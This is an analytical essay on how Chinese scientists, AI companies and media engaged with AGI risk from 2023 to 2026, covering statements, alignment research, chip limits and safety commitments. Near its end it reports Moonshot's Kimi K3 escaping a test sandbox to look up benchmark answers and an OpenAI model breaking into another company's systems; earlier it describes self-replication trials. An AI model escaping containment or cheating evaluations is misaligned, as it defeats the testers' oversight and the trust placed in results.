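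Zeng said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue, a scholar of public policy, complained that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Better coordination between governments would address Xue's concern but not Zeng's, which is a reason not to build superintelligence at all until someone finds a way to keep it safe.

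Zhang Ya-Qin has signed seven of the eight texts, all except the pause letter, which is more than anyone else discussed here. They range from the one-sentence warning of 2023 to a call for a conditional ban on superintelligence, with calls for tests, audits and release delays in between. He evidently doesn't see near-term misuse and eventual loss of control as competing concerns.

Zhou Bowen is more interested in how to build safe systems. He has described the shift he wants as one from making AI safe to making safe AI, which means designing safety in from the start. The paper that sets out his "AI-45° Law" also arranges safety techniques into three layers:

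- Approximate alignment makes a model behave roughly as people want, for instance by training it on examples of good answers.
- The intervenable layer lets people inspect or correct the system while it works.
- The reflectable layer has the system examine its own actions and improve its understanding of human values.

The more independently a system acts, the more its safety would depend on the second and third layers. Logogram points out that several items on the list, such as understanding a model's internal workings, are still research goals, not usable tools. Logogram also finds no obvious fundamental difference between the training of Zhou's flagship model, SafeWork-R1, and that of ordinary frontier models, so the engineering does not yet achieve what the slogan about making safe AI describes.

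Zhang Bo of Tsinghua thinks machines cannot become intelligent while they obey people completely, and that developers have to allow them some freedom and initiative. He has also said that we would lose control of machines more intelligent than ourselves and should restrict them. His position differs seriously from Zhou's. If Zhang is right, safety and capability cannot both keep rising at 45 degrees past some point, because gaining more of one means giving up some of the other.

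They also disagree about timing and causes. Zhang Bo worries about unreliable systems now and conscious machines later, whereas the deceptive model Yao describes would need to be intelligent but not conscious. Huang would rather strengthen defenses than slow down, and has called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, while doubting that this would happen.

### What Chinese research takes from Western work

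Signing a statement takes a professor little effort, but a research programme takes years of work. One possible sign of adoption is the survey of AI alignment that Ji Jiaming, Qiu Tianyi and colleagues at Peking University and elsewhere published in October 2023. Alignment means making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Yang Yaodong, who leads Peking University's alignment group and signed the Beijing and Venice statements, was a senior author. Gao Wen is listed last, as he was on the 2021 paper about strong AI.

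The survey draws most of its methods from American and British research. It covers training on human feedback, a method researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It also covers OpenAI's proposal for two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge, and Russell's idea that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Its account of the dangers, including power-seeking and models that only appear to share their makers' goals, comes largely from Western AI-safety writing. It draws on far more Western work on AI danger than Liu and colleagues, who had cited three such works two years earlier.

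Ji and colleagues mainly organise existing research. They name robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as the four aims for an aligned system, and they divide the field into "forward alignment", which trains the system, and "backward alignment", which checks the result and governs its use. The two form a cycle because the findings from backward alignment inform the next round of training. The scheme is useful, but a survey like this only shows that its authors know the literature well. It isn't evidence that any lab works this way.

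The Peking University group's later work went beyond summary. It found that language models tend to revert to what they learned in their original training when they are trained further, so a little extra training can undo much of their alignment. The paper won a best-paper award at a leading language-technology conference in 2025. If the finding holds generally, it is a problem for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them.

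At Fudan University, Pan Xudong and colleagues tested whether AI models could replicate themselves, one of the dangers behind the Beijing red lines. They reported in December 2024 that an open-weight model from Meta had made a working copy of itself in 50 per cent of trials, and one from Alibaba in 90 per cent. The researchers had supplied the tools and told the models to do it, so the trials did not show whether the models would try it unprompted. Pan signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. The experiment and the red lines, which came from an international dialogue, are clearly part of the same discussion, whichever influenced the other.

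It is less clear how much Chinese research resembles this work. A reader of logogram's essay searched CSET's map of scientific literature and found only eight clusters of AI-safety papers in which China produced more than a tenth of the papers. These clusters mostly covered explainability, safe reinforcement learning and attacks on models. One contained "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that Liu and colleagues had cited. Most of these subjects matter for everyday reliability whether or not anyone builds AGI, so a Chinese paper about them doesn't imply that its authors fear losing control of AI.

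### Does this community matter?

In 2023, before the dialogues began, a pseudonymous writer in China called Lao Mein told Western readers not to get their hopes up. Lao Mein argued that a sentence about AI risk in a Peking University paper proved little, because Chinese scientists had learned what to say to Western colleagues to get papers published. By Lao Mein's account, the Chinese forums on AI safety consisted mostly of expatriates translating Western ideas, and only one group was doing technical alignment work, which its founder funded himself. Lao Mein also wrote that China wanted to win, and that no scientist would recommend a treaty proposed by Americans to a friend in the Politburo while America was trying to cripple Chinese AI.

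Lao Mein did not think that Chinese people found the danger absurd. Colleagues tended to be interested and said they might change jobs if a company paid well for work on it, but then went back to their tasks. On this account, the field's lack of good salaries and status was a bigger problem than any lack of arguments.

One reader complained that the post had no links to support its claims. Another, who had recently talked about AI safety to a major Chinese magazine, reported over 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A third reader suggested that if Beijing feared chatbots would threaten political stability, it might agree to limit large models for that reason alone. Lao Mein answered that stopping while behind would amount to losing.

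Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has argued the other side at the greatest length. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast about Concordia's report of the same name, its researcher Kwan Yee Ng disputed claims by influential figures that China did not care about AI risk. According to the programme's summary, safety work in China is much more advanced than people generally realise. Concordia knows the field better than almost anyone, but it is hardly a neutral judge. Lao Mein had singled it out as the only significant safety group in the country. Ng and Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, also co-wrote the Peking University survey, so the survey and Concordia's reports are not fully independent evidence of the field's growth.

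Lao Mein had expected that, on the existing path, China would still have no AI safety field in five years, but within about two years there were research groups at Peking University, Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes how Concordia held its own safety forum in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, which Premier Li Qiang opened.

The idea that scientists profess concern only for the benefit of Western partners also hasn't held up well. It is somewhat plausible for the open letters, which Western organisations wrote, and for a panel in Washington, but it doesn't explain Huang's 2015 article or the many speeches in Chinese that logogram collected.

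After both the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, participating scientists took their joint proposals to senior Chinese officials, which is close to what Lao Mein thought unimaginable. The officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", according to the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. This is the organisers' own account of a private meeting, and the officials may only have been polite to eminent guests, but the subject evidently wasn't too strange to raise. In July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known mention of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that this does not yet show that China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that safety researchers do.

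Lao Mein's forecast of what China would do about the risk looks much better. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among the leading figures in China's AI safety association. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2025 that the government was backing the association probably mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, and that promoting innovation came first. None of the eight texts has led to a known pause or delayed training run at a Chinese lab.

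## What Chinese AI companies say about AGI and how fast to build it, 2023–2026

Most heads of Chinese AI companies did not sign the open letters or take part in the dialogues. They talk about AGI at product launches, investor meetings and industry conferences, where they are usually promoting their companies or products. Several call AGI or superintelligence their aim, and a few have offered a date, but none is known to have said that their own company should build it more slowly. Their labs are still progressing more slowly than they would like, for reasons largely unrelated to AGI risk.

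### Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek

DeepSeek has aimed at AGI from the beginning. When the trading firm High-Flyer named its new AI organisation in May 2023, it promised to focus on "real human-level artificial intelligence", as Yu reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). Liang Wenfeng, who founded both firms, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away but would come within our lifetimes.

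Liang set out his plans at greater length in May 2026, in a four-hour online meeting with investors. A purported transcript began to circulate in July. Momentum Works (2026), which translated part of it, warns that Liang has not confirmed it, so we can't be sure of his exact words. His aim is better established. The Next Web, following Bloomberg, reported in May that he put AGI and open models ahead of short-term revenue (*DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*). Jiang and Chen reported in June that he had told investors this repeatedly (*How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*).

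The blogger Koutian Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, gives a fuller English version, in which Liang compares progress towards AGI to climbing a ladder:

1. Chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps, was last year's rung.
2. Agents, which use software to carry out whole tasks, are this year's.
3. Continual learning would let a model go on learning from its work, as a new employee does.
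4. Self-iteration would come next, with the model doing the research for its own successor.
5. Embodied intelligence, meaning robots that can do chores or care for the elderly, comes last.

The fourth rung is recursive self-improvement. Liang calls it a singularity but says it will probably be a long, gradual process. In Momentum Works' translation, he adds that progress has "no critical point" but may become non-linear because AI can speed up AI research. He gives no date and admits that nobody has yet found a way to make continual learning work.

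According to Liang, DeepSeek now judges a new model primarily by how well it helps the company build the next one. He considers this the fastest route to AGI. For now, the models do this work alongside people, so DeepSeek would not be crossing the Beijing red line on autonomous self-improvement.

ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Liang was raising money and had little reason to dwell on them, so his silence is weak evidence of what he privately thinks. The investors' failure to ask is more telling, because he was describing a plan for AI that designs its own successors. They seem to have been more worried about whether Huawei's chips could train it.

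Liang often talks about "restraint", by which he means working on very few things and passing up easy profits. He thinks this improves DeepSeek's chances of building AGI. A foreign reader might mistake the word for caution about AGI.

### Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot

Alibaba made the boldest public statement about AGI of any large Chinese company. In September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), told developers in Hangzhou that AGI would pave the way for superintelligence, which could produce "super scientists" who solve problems at unimaginable speed, according to The Guardian's *China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up* (2026).

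In Wu's three-stage roadmap, AI first learns from people, then assists them by acting on its own, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. The last stage closely resembles Liang's fourth rung. Wu gave no date for it, but he expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. The Guardian links the speech to a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about £40 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, so planned investment backed it. But the speech also sent Alibaba's shares to their highest price in nearly four years, so Wu had a commercial reason to talk about superintelligence.

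Tang Jie of Z.ai was more guarded at AGI-Next, the January 2026 summit in Beijing. In ChinaTalk's abridged translation, he described AGI as very long-term work that would not bring quick results. He was confident that a major new method would appear in 2026, and thought that longer memory and continual learning might together make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans".

Tang also said that AI might one day be conscious, and that self-awareness in models was possible and worth exploring. Other senior scientists (Liu and colleagues, and Zhang Bo) treat machine consciousness as a danger. Tang had signed the Venice statement on red lines in 2024. Exploring self-awareness is compatible with that statement if the research stops short of the red lines, but Tang didn't say in the translated talk how a lab would know when it was getting close.

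Yang Zhilin of Moonshot came closest to answering the case for slowing down. He ended a technical talk by quoting a conversation with his company's model, Kimi. In ChinaTalk's summary, the answer was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that we can't allow fear to halt progress. This is a weak argument against a slowdown because it compares carrying on with giving up altogether. Delaying AGI by five years to allow more testing would not mean giving up that upper bound.

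### MiniMax, ByteDance and Baidu

MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that AGI would certainly be achieved and would serve the general public. A year later, Xue (2026), a vice-president of the company, made a similar point at a forum at Fudan University, describing MiniMax's goal as sharing intelligence with users all over the world.

ByteDance's Seed team says less in public about AGI, but the company has spent money on pursuing it. In January 2025 ByteDance started Seed Edge, a long-term AGI research programme with its own computing power and longer periods between staff assessments. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found that their researchers feared Seed more than any other competitor.

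Robin Li of Baidu is the best-known sceptic about timing. At a technology fair in Paris in May 2024, he said that AGI was more than ten years away, while others were talking of two or five. He still wanted faster progress, and said in the same conversation that he feared AI was improving too slowly.

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who has signed most of the public warnings, told The Guardian that some Chinese groups are working towards AGI but that most companies are trying to build better applications.

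### The odds at AGI-Next

The last question to the AGI-Next panel was how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, put it to four people:

| Speaker | Answer |
|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "Quite high" |
| Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba's Qwen | 20 per cent, which he called very optimistic |
| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | No figure; China caught up in the internet age and could do well in consumer AI |
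| Tang Jie, Z.ai | No figure; there is a real gap in research, but conditions are improving |

Lin called the question dangerous because speakers at such an event aren't supposed to sound pessimistic. This makes his low figure more credible than a high one would have been.

Yao and Lin agreed about the obstacles more than their answers suggest. Both thought that China lacked the best chips and that Chinese researchers and investors preferred low-risk projects. Yao put more weight on how quickly Chinese firms copy and improve what others have shown to work, as they did with electric cars. That is a better reason to expect them to stay close behind the leader than to expect them to lead. Yao conceded that China's main unsolved problem might be finding new methods.

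The panelists all discussed how to go faster. The panel covered how AI companies were specialising, the next big method, agents and China's prospects, but safety was not a separate topic. Tang hoped the government could free talented researchers from routine work, and Li Guangmi closed by asking for more capital and computing power for AGI.

The summit's closing speaker, the academic Zhang Bo, did talk about alignment. According to Stellar Moments' *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation* (2026), he doubted that machines should align with humans at all, because people are often greedy and deceptive and machines might inherit these faults. He wanted to govern the people who build and use AI before governing the machines. His objection to copying human behaviour does not apply to keeping the ability to switch a machine off, which most people who worry about loss of control want first.

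### Too few chips

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and nearly everyone in the industry there says this is the main limit on its speed. Lin said at AGI-Next that American labs put a huge amount of their computing power into research on next-generation models, while Qwen used the vast majority of its own to meet customers' demands.

Xu heard something different in the spring. Some labs told him that for every five chips, they used three for research, one for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) and one for post-training, which refines the model. Others gave about half their computing power to research. Both accounts may be right, because the 3:1:1 ratio leaves nothing for serving customers and so may cover only the chips a lab sets aside for development. Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, whose customers probably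 use an unusually large share of its computing power.

Xu explains why a lab with few chips would use so many of them for experiments. A large training run is very expensive and may fail, and most Chinese labs can't afford many. They therefore test ideas on a small scale, discard most of them and use the rest in the next large run. An American lab with more chips can test more ideas at once and repeat a failed run sooner.

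The shortage also holds back researchers. Liang says that those with little computing power run fewer experiments and so learn less, and he concludes that the talent gap with America is essentially a computing gap. If he is right, more chips would take time to have their full effect, because researchers would still have to gain experience.

Labs have found ways around the export controls. Asia Society's visitors to the July 2026 World AI Conference learned that Chinese labs still train frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. Z.ai has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. Huawei has apparently allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. ChinaTalk notes that Liang said other companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Adapting a model to Chinese chips takes up engineers'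 time, which slows development.

Beijing has added to the chip shortage. Washington approved the sale of Nvidia's second-best chip, the H200, in December 2025, but Chinese customs officers reportedly had orders not to let it in. Beijing wants the industry to stop depending on foreign technology. A Chinese state research body found that AI data centres were using only 32 per cent of their capacity, according to The Guardian. China evidently has too few chips that can train a frontier model, though it has plenty of ordinary ones.

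Data is a bottleneck as well as chips. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was behind in high-quality labelled data, meaning examples prepared by people for post-training, and that about half of its core researchers were working on it. He said Chinese firms had been doing this work seriously for only about six months and that extra money would not speed it up, but he expected them to largely solve the problem within a year. If he is right, part of the American lead comes from having started earlier and would last for a while even without export controls.

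### Customers and shareholders

Commercial pressure can speed up a lab's model releases while slowing its progress towards AGI. In *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI*, an excerpt from their book, Ngai and Leung (2026) put the Chinese software market at roughly a quarter the size of the American one, partly because Chinese businesses prefer to build their own tools and dislike paying for services. Companies respond by cutting costs, selling abroad and concentrating on applications. The start-up 01.AI, for example, began developing large models in 2023 but soon turned to agents for tasks such as procurement and logistics. Adapting models for customers such as mining companies leaves engineers less time to develop the next generation.

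DeepSeek avoided outside money for three years by relying on Liang's personal wealth. It began seeking investment in spring 2026, apparently because it was alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American lab Anthropic, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*. If that is right, a Western lab's product sped up a Chinese lab at a time that can be dated, whereas no Western essay on AGI risk is known to have had a datable effect on a Chinese lab's speed, whether faster or slower.

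DeepSeek's funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan and valued the company at about 367.5 billion yuan before the investment, according to Sinocism (2026). Liang put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and a national AI investment fund 1 billion. Asia Society calls DeepSeek "partially state-owned" because of the fund's investment. On these figures, the fund would own about 0.25% of the company, which gives it some access but no power to decide how fast DeepSeek builds AGI.

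Public shareholders may have more effect. Z.ai and MiniMax already have them, and Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek may list in Shanghai in 2027. The city's STAR Market lets companies list before they make a profit, so an unprofitable lab can raise money there for chips.

An investor asked Liang how he would balance AGI research against the capital markets, and he replied that DeepSeek wanted both. In the worst case, he said, if DeepSeek made no further technical progress, it could still support itself by selling access to its existing models. He said this to reassure investors about failure and was not considering a pause. But if he is right about the business, DeepSeek could survive a period without better models, at least if its rivals also stopped improving theirs.

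### Slow, but not by choice

Liang wants DeepSeek to buy as many chips as it can at a reasonable price. He told investors that if the company managed to spend 20 billion (presumably yuan) this year, its purchasing department would have done an awesome job.

DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on whatever interests them. Liang expects this apparently slower approach to bring AGI closer, because he thinks tired people under pressure have fewer good ideas. He also says that most setbacks would delay DeepSeek by six months or a year at most and would not stop it from succeeding. This suggests that a short slowdown would not hurt DeepSeek much, but he has not said so publicly.

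In July 2026, a few days after the remarks attributed to Liang had spread online, DeepSeek told investors that it was suspending its second round of fundraising for now (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Nobody has linked the pause to worries about AGI. It could still delay some chip purchases, so a later gap between DeepSeek's model releases would be poor evidence of caution.

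The government, rather than the AI companies, chose to accept slower progress by restricting imports of Nvidia chips for the sake of self-reliance. In Grace and Graylin's *Virtual Fireside*, Alvin Graylin takes these restrictions and China's strict AI rules as signs that Beijing isn't racing, because a country racing for supremacy "doesn't brake its own runners". They show that speed isn't Beijing's only priority. But a government might also accept a delay now to secure a chip supply that Washington can't cut off, which would be a sensible strategy for a long race.

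### Written promises

Some Chinese labs have made or written commitments that could affect how fast they develop AI. Two of the three main documents contain a condition for stopping.

| Document | Who made it | Condition for stopping development |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, including Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Yes. A company will not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds |
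| AI Industry Alliance safety commitments, December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | None |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yes. A model that crosses a red line calls for suspending development, deployment or both |

Zhipu's promise in Seoul has the strongest wording. It was the only company from mainland China among the original signatories, and it agreed to stop in an extreme case. The signatories were to set their own thresholds and publish them in a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Zhipu did not publish one by then, and until it does, nobody outside the company can tell what would require it to stop.

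Under the Chinese alliance's commitments, companies should set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be open about what the models can do. A company could do all of this while building AI as fast as possible.

The 2025 framework is more specific, sorting models into green, yellow and red zones according to how dangerous they prove in tests. Green models can go ahead with routine monitoring, yellow ones need stronger safeguards and tighter control over their release, and red ones require a halt to "development, deployment or both". A lab could therefore keep a dangerous model off the market and carry on training its successor. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the scheme to recent models in 2025, none reached the red zone. The framework binds only those who adopt it. Asia Society finds little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to Alibaba's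 or DeepSeek's models before release, or that its test results affect whether regulators approve them.

### What the companies do in 2026

Asia Society's visitors reported in July 2026 that Chinese frontier labs mostly treat safety as complying with the government's rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Grace and Graylin report that only half of the leading Chinese developers published safety results with their models, and that Chinese models were much more likely than American ones to answer sensitive questions about biology. Graylin also wrote the relevant part of the Asia Society report, so the two accounts are not independent.

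Graylin and several people at the conference blame the export controls for part of this, arguing that a lab without enough chips will use them to make its model more capable and skimp on testing. They are probably partly right, because thorough testing of agents does take a lot of computing power. But the labs want more chips anyway, so the argument serves their interests. Labs also need no chips to publish the results of tests they have already done, and a lab with twice as many chips might use them to train a bigger model.

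Graylin says in a single sentence that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released just before the July conference, escaped a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software) and looked up the answers to a benchmark on the code-sharing site GitHub. He compares this with recent cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and points out that the three American companies' closed models "did the real damage" (OpenAI's broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face), while K3 only cheated on a test. He blames badly configured test environments for all four incidents.

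The comparison makes K3 look better than it should. There are only four cases, and the damage depended partly on what each model found once it was out. A model that leaves its test environment to get a better score is also doing something its testers didn't want, however it gets out. It isn't clear how Moonshot responded, and none of its models is known to have been delayed as a result.

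## How Western essays on AGI were read in China, 2024–2026

The signatures and speeches examined so far come from a few prominent people. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, tried to find out how far Western writing on AGI has spread beyond them. During a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, he collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four Western essays. AI Frontiers published his results in May 2026.

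### The essays and their readers

All four essays expect superintelligence within a few years:

- *Situational Awareness* (2024) is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund. This is the essay that calls for an American AI Manhattan Project.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that rival states may deter one another from developing superintelligence.
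- *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a detailed scenario in which an American company races a fictional Chinese one called DeepCent. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other people slow down in time to keep some control.
- *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is Dario Amodei's survey of the main risks of "powerful AI" and the defences against them. He names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, with a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

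| Essay | Chinese sources | Estimated readership | Sources that mention US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Probably over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | Probably over 1 million | 18% |

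Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more than that. The liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads about *AI 2027* reached nearly 200,000 views and threads about Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000. These are counts of views, so a person who read five articles is counted five times.

Of the 61 sources, 52 took no position on the essay they described, but Duff still calls the coverage serious and sympathetic. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it came out and described him as "gentle and elegant", although he is one of the best-known supporters of American chip controls against China. A Zhihu user compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing where to eat while the front is already over the cliff.

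Some of the interest had little to do with safety. About a year after it appeared, *Situational Awareness* attracted a second wave of articles, which AI Frontiers attributes to the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.

### What the Chinese versions left out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. Many of them softened or removed passages that named China as an adversary. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news provider, published a near-complete translation of *The Adolescence of Technology* that omitted the paragraph singling out the Communist Party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the party with "large state entities". AI Era's summary of *AI 2027* included a timeline with every reference to China removed.

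AI Era's cuts to *AI 2027* change its argument. In the scenario, competition between the United States and China pushes both to take risks with safety despite signs that their AI systems have the wrong goals. A reader of AI Era's timeline would learn that machines might overtake people in 2027, but not why the people in the scenario find it so hard to stop building them.

The cuts also make the sympathetic coverage harder to interpret. Readers of the Wall Street News translation were responding to a version in which Amodei warns about AI and authoritarian misuse in general terms. On Zhihu, where many people seem to have read *AI 2027* in English, commenters repeatedly objected to its treatment of China. One asked why former OpenAI people hated China when, by the commenter's count, Chinese immigrants made up 28 per cent of the company. A few said that Beijing should take a harder line with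 the United States, a reaction that a writer hoping for restraint would not want.

These comments come from *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an earlier and smaller study that two pseudonymous writers, jeanne_ and eeeee, posted on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. It covers nine Chinese articles, videos and discussions, most of which appeared within four days of the scenario's release. jeanne_ and eeeee found that writers with small audiences kept more of the sensitive material. One blogger described Chinese spies stealing an American model but called China "East Big" (东大). Another covered the theft, and even Taiwan, under the heading of science fiction, in a piece that had 24 views after two weeks.

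### Who decided to cut it

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these choices, partly from self-censorship and partly because their readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. He thinks state instruction is less likely, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some Chinese sources discuss the awkward passages openly.

Self-censorship fits the evidence well. One report left out a paragraph, another used a euphemism and a third discussed the matter frankly. An order from the censors would probably have produced more uniform results. Some of the similarities may come from copying. jeanne_ and eeeee noticed that several Chinese reports gave the length of *AI 2027* as 76 pages instead of 71, so one editor's decision to leave out China could easily have spread to other outlets along with the mistake.

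Readers' interests are a less convincing explanation. They may explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence between states, attracted only six sources. But a translator who omits only one paragraph, on the Communist Party, isn't doing it to keep readers from getting bored, and the Zhihu commenters were very interested in the rivalry when they could discuss it.

The state plays a part even in self-censorship. Writers leave things out because they fear losing their accounts or worse, and the government created that fear without needing to issue any instruction about AGI. For the AI Era article, which also ran on Sina Finance and the state-run news site The Paper, jeanne_ and eeeee could not tell whether the author, an editor, the publisher's rules or an official was responsible.

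They suggest watching for changes. If Beijing came to see AGI as an urgent national security issue, they would expect it to block foreign forecasts more consistently, allow less variety in domestic discussion and put out its own message. Duff saw no coherent official narrative a year later. That is some evidence that the subject was still open in early 2026, though officials can take a subject seriously and still leave technology bloggers alone.

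### How foreign ideas reach Chinese regulators

Duff's case for influence relies on Matt Sheehan's work on how China makes its AI rules. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the real world, such as a popular new app, creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology then determine how officials understand it. Academics, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about solutions in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers. Foreign ideas mostly enter through the "world of ideas".

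*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), for example, follows the rules on deepfakes back to late 2017, when a user of the American site Reddit put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. The first article about deepfakes in Chinese state media, in August 2018, reported on an American military research project to detect fake videos. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and it went viral. Almost every early state media article on deepfakes cited American research.

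Two months after the clip appeared, a subcommittee of China's legislature proposed a ban on faking people's likenesses. The CAC, the internet regulator, asked an industry alliance to study the technology, and that November it issued rules requiring labels on faked audio and video. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report that reviewed American and European bills and argued for a less sinister name, "deep synthesis". The CAC used that name in the regulation it drafted in January 2022 and completed in November. The regulation covered more than deepfakes, including AI-written text. Sheehan thinks Tencent may have contributed to this broader scope by advertising so many uses for the technology.

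Foreign ideas can therefore pass through newspapers and company reports into binding Chinese rules. But in this case a Chinese scandal prompted regulators to act, and American research mainly helped them understand it. Sheehan is also cautious about how much foreign influence he can prove. An expert whom the CAC consulted on another regulation pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use, and China later created a similar-looking algorithm registry. But a Chinese legal scholar had called for one in 2016, and China had long registered everything from books to the colour of cars.

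It would be harder for concerns about AGI risk to influence policy. Deepfakes and delivery apps had upset many people in China before the CAC acted, and Sheehan describes the CAC as unusually responsive to public anger. Nobody in China has yet had a comparable experience of losing control of an AI system. Sheehan also notes that few people in the Chinese debate will go against the party's stated aims. Since 2017, one of those aims has been to lead the world in AI by 2030. An adviser could suggest a new safety test without challenging that aim, but would find it much harder to suggest a delay.

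Regulators also rely on a fairly small group of experts. More than a hundred may advise on a single regulation, and the CAC sometimes asks outsiders to draft parts of it. If thirty of them had read Amodei closely, that would matter more than a million views on WeChat, though neither Sheehan nor Duff shows that they have.

### From readers to labs

Duff conjectures in AI Frontiers that AI Era and Synced (机器之心), two large WeChat accounts, may influence policymakers and lab employees, but he offers no interviews or readership data to support this. Lab researchers can also read the essays in English, so the Chinese summaries may matter most to people who don't build models.

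The figure of 85 per cent is easy to misread, because a neutral summary of a frightening essay reveals little about what the summary's writer believes. People did give opinions on Zhihu, and they were divided. Some thought *AI 2027* deserved attention because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been largely accurate. Others called it "semi-science fiction" or suspected that its real purpose was to influence American policy.

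The essays' wide readership doesn't seem to have made the Chinese public gloomy about AI. Asterisk, an American magazine, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to bring more benefit than harm, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. The essays' readers are a small minority and may think differently. People can also expect great benefits while fearing a catastrophe, as many respondents to Zeng Yi's 2021 survey did.

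Duff's more modest conclusion is better supported. He argues that wide coverage makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced AI without knowing that people might lose control of it. He also expects that foreign participants in unofficial talks with Chinese experts can spend less time explaining the basic dangers. Both claims require only that Chinese developers and experts have come across the warnings. A developer who knows about the danger may still decide that it is remote or that somebody else will deal with it.

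### Amodei's September essay

Duff finished his study before the American lab heads began asking for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Chinese readers' response to this proposal is a harder test of their sympathy than their response to a warning, because the proposal would affect China directly, while a warning requires little of them.

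Chinese writers responded as quickly as before. About an hour after the essay appeared, the blogger 瓦砾村夫 (2026) published *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同* on Sina Finance, which included a long translation. The translation kept Amodei's remark about leaving AI in the hands of "authoritarian powers" and his plan for democracies to coordinate among themselves and, where possible, with authoritarian governments.

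The summary by Synced (机器之心), *AI真的跑太快？* ("Is AI really running too fast?", 2026), followed early the next morning. It explained the proposal carefully, including that Amodei wanted a slower pace, not a pause. It was less direct about China, saying only that he wanted America to place further restrictions on its "rivals" (对手). It ended with internet users who "weren't buying it at all" and accused Anthropic of hype, or of capturing the market first and welcoming regulation afterwards. Synced didn't say which country these users came from.

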